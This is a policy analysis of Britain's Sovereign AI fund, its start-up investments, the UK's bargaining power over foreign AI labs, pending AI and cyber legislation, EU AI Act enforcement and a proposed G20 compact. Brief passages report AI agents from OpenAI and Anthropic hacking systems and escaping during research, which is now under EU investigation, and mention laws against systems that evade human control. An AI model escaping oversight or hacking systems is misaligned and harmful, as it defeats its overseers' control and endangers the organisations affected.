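The unit took 15 months to become a fund. Matt Clifford's plan had recommended giving it powers to invest directly in companies, create joint ventures and promise to buy products in advance. In June 2025 a peer complained in the Lords that the government had promised details by spring, and asked which of those powers the unit would have. Kendall partly answered in a letter to the science committee that December, saying the unit would have up to £500 million to help start-ups become "national AI champions". James Wise, a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton, would chair it. By then the unit had put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, and was supporting a £5 million fellowship.

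Liz Kendall launched the Sovereign AI venture fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving company. A venture fund buys shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and gains on a few to cover the losses. James Wise's fund does this with public money, so taxpayers take the losses and keep the gains, according to Anglofuturism's summary of his account in *James Wise*.

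Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they don't choose most of the companies. The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments, a company the government owns (Narayan, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*). An independent committee makes the vast majority of the decisions, and the company's board can take exceptional ones. The fund's managing partner chairs the committee, and the investor Suzanne Ashman took up that post in August. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* records that more than 60 people competed for the job and that ministers had no part in the choice. This distance from ministers should protect the fund from lobbying by politically favoured companies. It also makes it harder for a minister to use a shareholding in a dispute with a lab or with Washington.

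### What a company receives

The fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, though Sovereign AI's *Our mission* gives an upper limit of £20 million. The fund invests on market terms, usually alongside private funds.

Companies can also each get free time on the public supercomputers worth up to about £1 million. Kendall (2026) said in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that the unit had signed five "right of first refusal" deals in return. These give it an early chance to invest when a company next raises money, but they do not let the state stop a foreign company from buying the start-up.

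Companies that the fund invests in get visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas each for research staff. The free visas can cover the immigration health surcharge as well as application fees, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Kendall also promised to pay the legal fees of any start-up working with the fund that wants to "flip" to being a British limited company. Many founders register in the United States to please American investors, so paying these fees is a cheap way to bring their companies under British law.

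Help with procurement could matter more than any of this, because a young company needs customers. On 31 August the government opened a £100 million scheme through which public bodies pay start-ups to solve particular problems, such as making the NHS more productive. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) says that companies can get some of the money upfront and will keep the intellectual property they create. Ordinary purchasing is harder to change. In June a peer pointed out that Narayan had admitted government procurement was too hard for British start-ups, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The minister answering the peer said that the government does not select or exclude suppliers purely by nationality.

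In October the Treasury added £60 million to the fund, which will expand into robotics and other industrial uses of AI. The Budget gave the Sovereign AI unit £140 million in all, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts the other £80 million as money for procurement. That would bring the procurement scheme to £180 million over its lifetime, less than 1 per cent of what the public sector spends on digital technology in a year.

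The money available for shares may be much less than £500 million. In a June answer, Narayan said the £500 million backs research funding, procurement and other support as well as investment. The unit's research and development offer is £282 million, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. If that comes out of the £500 million, as his wording suggests, about £218 million is left for shares. October's addition would raise this to about £278 million, enough for about 28 investments of £10 million each.

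### The investments so far

By late November 2026 the fund had bought shares in at least seven companies. It does not publish how much it invested, so the table shows the stake that £10 million, the top of its usual range, would have bought in five of them, at $1.35 to the pound.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Whole funding round | Company's valuation | £10 million as a share of the round | £10 million as a share of the company |
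|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | not published | not published | unknown | unknown |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | about 1.2% | about 0.3% |
| OLIX | 30 July | nine figures | over $1 billion | at most 14% | under 1.4% |
| Fractile | 11 November | over £500 million | over £5 billion | under 2% | about 0.2% |
| Agon | 23 November | $70 million | $450 million | about 19% | about 3% |

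For all five, the size of the state's share, any board seat and any condition about staying in Britain are undisclosed. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says that venture funds do not comment on figures because they are "commercially sensitive". That is normal in private investing, but the British Business Bank, the state's development bank, announced that it had put $20 million into Ineffable in the same deal, which would be about 0.4 per cent of the company. Even if Sovereign AI had invested £20 million, the two together would own less than 1 per cent.

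Callosum, the first investment, is building software that lets different kinds of chip and model work together as one system. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) describes the size of the investment as undisclosed. Callosum fits the fund's stated aims well. Wise says Britain does not need its chips to be made only in Britain, and that three or four suppliers would be enough to prevent a sudden cutoff. Software that moves work easily between suppliers would make that plan more practical, whoever owned Callosum.

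Fractile designs AI chips in London and Bristol. Its investors in November included CapitalG, which is Alphabet's growth fund, the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint, and the British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A company that can raise over £500 million hardly needs £10 million from the state, and a large order would probably matter more to it. The hardware plan's £150 million for inference chips would let ministers offer Fractile or its rival OLIX a contract many times the size of the fund's usual investment.

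Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where armed forces can test AI systems without the cost of real exercises. It has its headquarters in London and an office in Berlin, and its founders describe it as European. The Sovereign AI fund invested alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology useful for defence. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* does not give the amount each fund invested, but two public investors in a $70 million round could easily have had enough bargaining power to negotiate a board seat. The state may therefore have more influence over Agon than over the much better-known Ineffable.

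The fund has also backed Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Alphabet created Isomorphic in 2021 to design medicines using DeepMind's methods. At the fund's launch in April, ministers said that backing British companies early would reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants". Investing in Isomorphic supports jobs in London, but it is hard to see how it reduces that reliance.

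### Could Ineffable become a British frontier lab?

Ineffable is the fund's most plausible candidate. Its founder, David Silver, led the research on AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. He now wants to build a "superlearner" by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The labs behind ChatGPT and Gemini also use reinforcement learning, but they start with models trained on large amounts of human writing. Silver compares human data to "a kind of fossil fuel", according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, and thinks a system learning from its own experience could keep improving.

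Games suit this method because a computer can play millions of them and the winner is always clear. In science or business, trials are slow and success is often hard to score. Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulated environments, so a lot depends on whether the simulations are realistic enough for the skills to carry over. If a superlearner matched a leading language model on practical scientific work with far less computing, the case for Ineffable would be strong. The company had no product in June, when *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its choice of computing supplier.

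For now, money is less of an obstacle for Ineffable than for most British start-ups, because its first funding round raised about £815 million. That is a little less than the £1 billion assumed earlier for one competitive training run using current methods, so Silver will need either a cheaper method or much more money. Talent looks like the company's main strength. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, that four of the six new hires had worked with Silver at DeepMind. This partly supports Wise's view that the sale of DeepMind was not simply a loss, since Alphabet spent billions building a London team that a British company can now recruit from.

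Ineffable already depends more on American companies than DeepMind did before its sale. CNA reported in *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing* that two American venture firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the funding round, and that Google and Nvidia also invested. Ineffable then chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's newest chips. This makes Google an investor, a supplier and a likely competitor. The US government would find it harder to order a British company to withdraw a model than it did with Anthropic, but it could restrict the chips and cloud services that Ineffable uses.

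If Google or another American company offered to buy Ineffable in 2028, the British state could be forced to sell its shares. Venture investment contracts usually include a "drag-along" clause, which makes small shareholders sell once a large enough majority has agreed. Ineffable's contracts may include one too. The state would make a profit, perhaps a large one, but Ineffable would then belong to an American company.

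Ministers would have a better chance of stopping the sale under the National Security and Investment Act. According to Russell-Cooke's *Investing in AI companies*, the Act's duty to notify the government covers AI work only for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security. A general-purpose learner might fall outside those categories. Ministers can also examine deals outside this duty, but they would need to show a risk to national security, and blocking a company from the US, an ally, would be a difficult decision during trade talks. Agon would be easier to protect because defence is on the Act's list of sensitive sectors.

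A company can gradually move abroad without being taken over. Ineffable could raise billions more in California, open a larger laboratory there and eventually list its shares in New York. The fund's definition of a British company would not prevent this. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) calls companies "firmly anchored" if their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff are in Britain. Any one of these is enough, so Google DeepMind would qualify today because of its London researchers.

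For now, the company's strongest tie to the UK is probably that Silver and his colleagues want to work in London. Silver is also a professor at University College London. Leaders' personal preferences can keep a company in place for years, as Demis Hassabis's did with DeepMind, but only while those leaders stay in charge.

### A champion policy under another name?

Kendall used the language of champions in her letter, and at the launch Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, spoke of supporting "strategic national champions". Wise described something closer to private investing. He told the launch audience that his team backs companies it considers national priorities "on commercial terms", and that each must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success".

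The fund's practice fits Wise's description better. A traditional champion gets large sums, reliable contracts or protection from foreign competitors. Fractile received a state investment in a round that private investors dominated, and it will still have to compete with Nvidia. The policy is closer to a search for champions, in which the government makes many small investments and leaves the choice of winner to the market. The government could adopt a real champion policy later by placing large orders with the most successful companies.

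If the government had put the whole £560 million into new shares in Ineffable at its April valuation, it would own about 13 per cent of the company. That would probably be enough for a board seat and a negotiated say in any sale, but not for control. The whole fund would also depend on one unproven method. Spreading the money is the better investment strategy because it is much less risky, and one great success could still repay the whole fund. A 0.2 per cent stake in a company worth a trillion pounds, Kendall's stated ambition, would be worth £2 billion, ignoring dilution from later share issues.

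Ministers also want companies to stay in Britain, which a financial return does not ensure. They could get some control without buying a large stake by asking for a "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions. The British state already holds golden shares in Rolls-Royce and the defence company BAE Systems. The main objection is that a veto lowers the price a buyer would pay, so other investors would resist it. A sought-after company like Ineffable could refuse the state's money, but a smaller one that needed public computers or a first government contract would have more reason to agree. The fund would therefore do best to ask for such rights early, when its help matters most.

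Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* noted in April that the terms the fund would seek were not yet clear, and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. Such a promise would be milder than a veto and easier for private investors to accept. It would not have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, which kept its research in London anyway.

### Too small, or aimed at the wrong problem

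Wise told Anglofuturism that some critics think the state should stay out of venture investing, while others think the fund's £500 million is far too little to matter. He considers both criticisms partly fair. At the launch he answered the complaint about size by saying that the fund's investments could change a company's course, and that it would introduce founders to larger investors and to the British Business Bank. His answer is believable for a start-up like Callosum, but much less so for Fractile, which already had large investors.

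Some of the fund's critics want it to build a national AI model. In June a peer listed seven countries investing in their own, including France, South Korea and Switzerland, and asked why Britain was not using the fund to do the same. The minister replied that the fund concentrates on areas where Britain "can realistically develop a comparative advantage". Two weeks later, in the debate about Anthropic's export ban, a peer argued that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, could train such a model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", according to Westminster Brief. The government cited Ineffable and Cosine in response.

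A model that the Turing Institute trained for a few million pounds would be far from the frontier, but the state would own it and could run it in an emergency. The government has no published right to use what Ineffable or Cosine builds, except by buying it like any other customer. If ministers want the fund to reduce the damage from another cutoff, they could make such a right a condition of investment. Under a well-drafted licence, public services could keep running a copy of the model even if the company moved or changed hands.

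Other critics worry more about what happens after a start-up's first few years. In the same June debate, a peer said Britain was losing companies to foreign investors once they were ready to expand, and the minister agreed. Wise thinks the lack of capital for expansion is the deeper problem. He notes that Anthropic recently raised $65 billion in one round, an amount no institution in Britain could have provided. He blames rules that discouraged British pension funds from buying shares in young companies, and argues that a cap on fees treated years of work building a company the same as pressing a button to buy a share. As a result, very few British savers have shared in the success of British start-ups, while Canadian, Danish and American savers have.

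If Wise is right, changing those rules could do more to keep companies British than doubling his fund. Pension funds would not take orders from ministers, and they would sell if the price was good. But a company like Ineffable could raise more of its next round in Britain and would have less reason to move closer to its investors.

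## What Britain can offer the labs or withhold from them

Any British frontier lab is years away at best, so for now ministers have to bargain with foreign-owned labs. In a relationship like this, the side that would lose less by ending it usually has more power. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany used trade against its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of Germany's. Ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more, so Germany could win concessions without an open threat.

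In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call a country sensitive to a cutoff if it suffers straight away, and vulnerable if it goes on suffering after it has had time to adapt. A British bank that lost its AI model would be sensitive to the loss, but vulnerable only if it still had no decent substitute months later. Britain is mostly sensitive to losing any one lab, because rival labs sell similar models, but it is probably vulnerable to losing all the American labs at once.

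In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why some states have this power over many others at once. Payments, data and other global traffic tend to pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut others off. Martin gives the example of the International Criminal Court, whose officials lost access to their email accounts and had their bank accounts frozen after Donald Trump sanctioned the court in 2025.

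Washington used its authority over Anthropic in a similar way in June 2026. Britain has no equivalent authority. AISI sees unreleased models from several labs, but only while they agree to it. This access gives it some of the information that comes with being a hub. Farrell told Martin that a state without a big stick should look for "at least a medium-sized cudgel".

### What each side would lose

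The table covers the assets that ministers and their advisers mention most often. Each row assumes that Britain and a lab stop dealing with each other over that asset.

| Asset | What the lab would lose | What Britain would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | A small share of the £26 billion a year that the public sector spends on digital technology | Tools that departments have built services around, and months of work to replace them |
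| The British market | Customers in a country with a little over 3 per cent of the world economy | The lab's newest models, for businesses and cyber defenders alike |
| London research staff and offices | Researchers who are hard to replace; London is DeepMind's main base and OpenAI's planned largest research hub outside the United States | Skilled jobs, tax revenue and a source of founders such as David Silver |
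| AISI's testing skill | Free expert testing, which it could replace in months | Its only independent view of the lab's unreleased models |
| Chip design | Little at first; later, perhaps delays to new chips | Export income and a reputation as a reliable supplier |
| Planning and power for data centres | Sites where electricity costs about four times the American price | Part of the £45 billion of private investment pledged since July 2024 |
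| Diplomatic convening | A friendly host and a chance to shape common rules | Some of its influence over how other countries govern AI |

Government contracts are the easiest asset to value. If public bodies spent 1 per cent of their digital budgets on one lab's models, the lab would earn about £260 million a year. Anthropic recently raised about £48 billion in one funding round, more than 180 times as much. No lab would cancel a model to keep a British contract of that size, but a lab might give AISI an extra fortnight of testing, which would cost it far less. Britain can probably win small concessions by offering or withholding such contracts, so ministers would do well to decide which concessions they want.

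The government could make it a general rule that public bodies buy only frontier models AISI has tested before release. If the rule applied to every supplier, whether or not it had signed a memorandum, it would probably comply with the clause that keeps Google DeepMind's agreement from affecting competitions for public contracts. The government would have to accept using an older model when a lab refused testing, so the rule would work better with a tested fallback.

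The labs' London researchers would be the hardest asset for them to replace, but ministers cannot withhold people they do not employ. The government could refuse visas or raise taxes, but that would also hurt British universities and start-ups. Having researchers in London gives the labs a reason to stay on good terms with the government, which is useful in routine dealings but much less so in a serious dispute.

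Chip design is the closest thing Britain has to a hub in the AI supply chain, because Nvidia uses designs from Cambridge-based Arm in the processors that work alongside its AI chips. But the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm. If ministers restricted Arm's exports, they would hurt Nvidia and Arm before any lab. Customers would also start looking for designs that Britain could not block.

A newer idea is to use British chip expertise to check what labs are doing. In his October statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that managing the risks may increasingly depend on whether outsiders can verify companies' claims about how they develop and run their systems. He promised to explore how British hardware could help. For example, a tamper-proof device could record how much computing a training run used, so that an inspector could tell whether a lab had kept to an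 agreed limit. If governments ever agreed on such limits, Washington and Beijing might both prefer a device from a third country. That would give Britain real leverage, but no such agreement exists, and Britain has only promised to explore the technology.

The labs have the stronger bargaining position on data centres, because British electricity is so expensive that they can usually add computing capacity more cheaply elsewhere. Companies have committed £45 billion to British sites since July 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, but OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK shows how easily such a commitment can lapse.

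Comparing the assets one at a time probably overstates Britain's bargaining power, because a dispute over one can spread to the others. In a March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Chi Onwurah cited the competition regulator's finding that Amazon has 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Onwurah also pointed out that the United States can put a British company on its "entity list", cutting it off from cloud services, software and AI tools. The American government can combine its companies' strengths in a dispute, whereas Britain's assets are split among a Japanese group, American employers and several ministries.

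Tom Ough, writing in UnHerd, is more hopeful. He thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* This would reduce what Britain would lose in a break with the labs, though it would not make them need Britain more. Hirschman's argument suggests that reducing Britain's losses counts just as much.

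### The AI bill that has not appeared

Law is the tool Britain has used least. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The government first planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their large language models to AISI for testing. By June 2025 it had postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright.

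No such bill has followed under Starmer or Burnham. The delay was partly a concession to Washington, which barred British users from Anthropic's newest models a year later anyway. Ministers gave up a legal power over the labs without getting a written assurance of access in return, though they could argue that the concession helped AISI, which got Mythos 5 weeks before the EU's cybersecurity agency did.

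Mediafax reports that in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 per cent of people in Britain thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks. The question did not include the possibility that a company might respond by withdrawing its product from Britain, and some people would presumably have answered differently if it had.

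In September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security by disabling or getting round human authorities. It would also let ministers monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Because the ban depends on what a system could do, a lab could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would be illegal. MPs were due to debate the bill on 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

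The Commons business committee's more practical plan calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

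The separation is sensible because labs give AISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and they might be less willing to do so if the testers could use the results to ban a release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The LabourList article proposed making AISI the regulator because it already has the expertise. That would save time, but AISI might lose the labs' cooperation, on which its expertise depends. A separate regulator would not entirely solve the problem, since the labs would know that AISI's findings could end up as evidence.

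Ministers have been more willing to act on what chatbots tell the public. In March 2026 peers backed a government amendment that lets ministers change the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. They also voted to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. According to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal*, the minister opposed the new offence partly because it would apply only to companies based in Britain.

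### The October amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is now the nearest thing Britain has to frontier AI legislation. It updates 2018 rules on protecting essential services, such as hospitals, power stations and water companies, from cyberattack. It extends those rules to data centres and outside IT providers, and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Foreign data-centre operators must comply if they deliver the service in Britain, so in principle Parliament can regulate a company headquartered abroad.

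MPs and peers had already tried to attach stronger AI powers to it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Sobel and about ten colleagues proposed a "kill switch", a power for ministers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed something similar in the Lords, the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The reply is fair if the dangerous model runs abroad, in Tennessee for example, because closing British data centres would not stop it. The power would be more useful against a model running in Britain, the case the campaigners emphasised.

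Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers had intended in January 2025 to put the institute on a statutory footing, so his proposal was close to their earlier policy.

On 12 October Narayan said only that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to help them find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

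Critics disagree about how much power the amendment gives ministers. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. On her reading, the bill could treat a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the bill does too little. He describes a clause that lets ministers gather information after someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent, while companies report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

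Both could be partly right. The clause may reach developers in any country but apply mainly after something has gone wrong in a British essential service. That would give Britain a useful right to demand answers it can now only request, but it would not give AISI access to models before release. The labs cannot yet know what ministers will require, because the regulations do not exist.

The bill's other amendments might matter more to the labs. According to the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, the government's changes would create a regime for high-risk suppliers and let ministers set up a referral scheme, under which companies might have to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. If ministers applied the scheme to AI models, they could block a lab's sales to British banks or power companies. Together, those sales are worth far more than a single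 government contract. This would give Britain moderate leverage, but the peers mainly debated cyber security, and the scheme may never cover models.

In early December the bill was still not law. After a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* to pass it and to add a review of whether government services should come under the same rules. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools.

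### What the European Union's legal powers have produced

The European Union is the best comparison, because no leading American lab has its headquarters there either. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to guard against large-scale harms, including cyber-attacks and systems that escape human control.

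Four months later the Commission had obtained information but had not fined a lab or restricted a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their agents' hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so before the new powers took effect, perhaps because they knew these were coming. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected European organisations.

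The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The law exempts research activities, so the labs could argue that it doesn't apply because the agents escaped during research. The Commission could reply that the law covers poor risk assessment inside a company. Neither side has tested its argument, so it is too early to say whether the Commission's powers work.

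Despite the Commission's powers, European testers got Mythos 5 later than AISI did, and neither had access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch. But unlike AISI, European officials have a legal right to an explanation when something goes wrong.

Some British ministers think lighter rules earned AISI its access. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes the institute as central to Britain's attempt to play a different political role from Brussels. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, later told the BBC that a law forcing them to do so might cost Britain "access to the frontier models", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought that having rules and "no one to regulate" was as bad as having every company and no rules.

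Some evidence supports his worry about products. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. If the AI Act accounts for the whole gap between Britain and the EU, it led developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred in the EU. Britain has no such law, so something else must also cause delays. The figures cover products on sale and do not show how labs treat government testers.

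Reynolds also has a point about market size. The EU has about a sixth of the world economy. If a lab's sales were proportional to economic output, the maximum European fine would cost it about two months of its European sales. The same fine in Britain would cost it nearly a year of its British sales. A lab that could tolerate the European law might therefore decide that a British copy was not worth the trouble, particularly if other countries might follow.

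This argument applies mainly to heavy British penalties, though, and is weak against British legislation in general. A lab that already writes safety documents for Brussels could send London a copy with almost no extra effort, and it would look odd to abandon British customers over that. Ministers could require the same incident reports that developers give the Commission, with a short deadline and modest fines. They would still have to reckon with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that British officials have already threatened developers with legislation to ensure transparency. Ministers would make that threat more credible by drafting a bill, and would weaken it each time they said on television that such a law would backfire.

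### Britain as convener

Burnham's main alternative to national law is international agreement. He told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it is close to the United States, on better terms with the EU and able to work with China, India and Brazil. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports that his office added that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Two days later the White House's request to the labs became public.

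Britain will chair the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit there on 27 and 28 November. According to Downing Street, it would rest on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
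- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and governments keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

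The labs have some reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a company that slows down to test its models carefully loses ground to rivals that do not. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November that lawmakers require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators, much of which is also on Burnham's list. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation. The King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland showed that Britain can bring the right people together.

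The G20 chair can set the agenda, circulate drafts and invite guests, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Trump, who dismissed worldwide regulation at the UN, would have to agree to any text. Butcher notes that AI companies have since signed a self-regulation pact in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so Britain has to persuade a government that already has its own arrangement with the labs. The most likely result is probably a text that the US can accept because it asks for little more than the companies already promise.

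Timing is another difficulty. The Manchester summit is almost a year away, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has warned that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of AI progress, but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. An agreement on reporting incidents might be possible much sooner than the whole compact, and British officials could start with the countries that already want such an agreement.

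In New York, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules, but Britain did not join. Burnham said his G20 plan would bring such proposals together, and a country acting as broker may have to avoid joining any one group to keep the United States in the talks. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called the group Britain's "natural allies". He linked Britain's absence to the government's wish to stay in step with the United States, which he said was partly due to Britain's special access to American models through AISI.

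If Jones is right, AISI's access gives Washington leverage over British diplomacy. Britain would have a better chance of making demands that a lab could not ignore if it acted with the EU and Canada, because the three together account for more than a fifth of the world economy. But AISI might then lose its early access to the next American model. Ministers have not said publicly how they weigh that access against the greater bargaining power.
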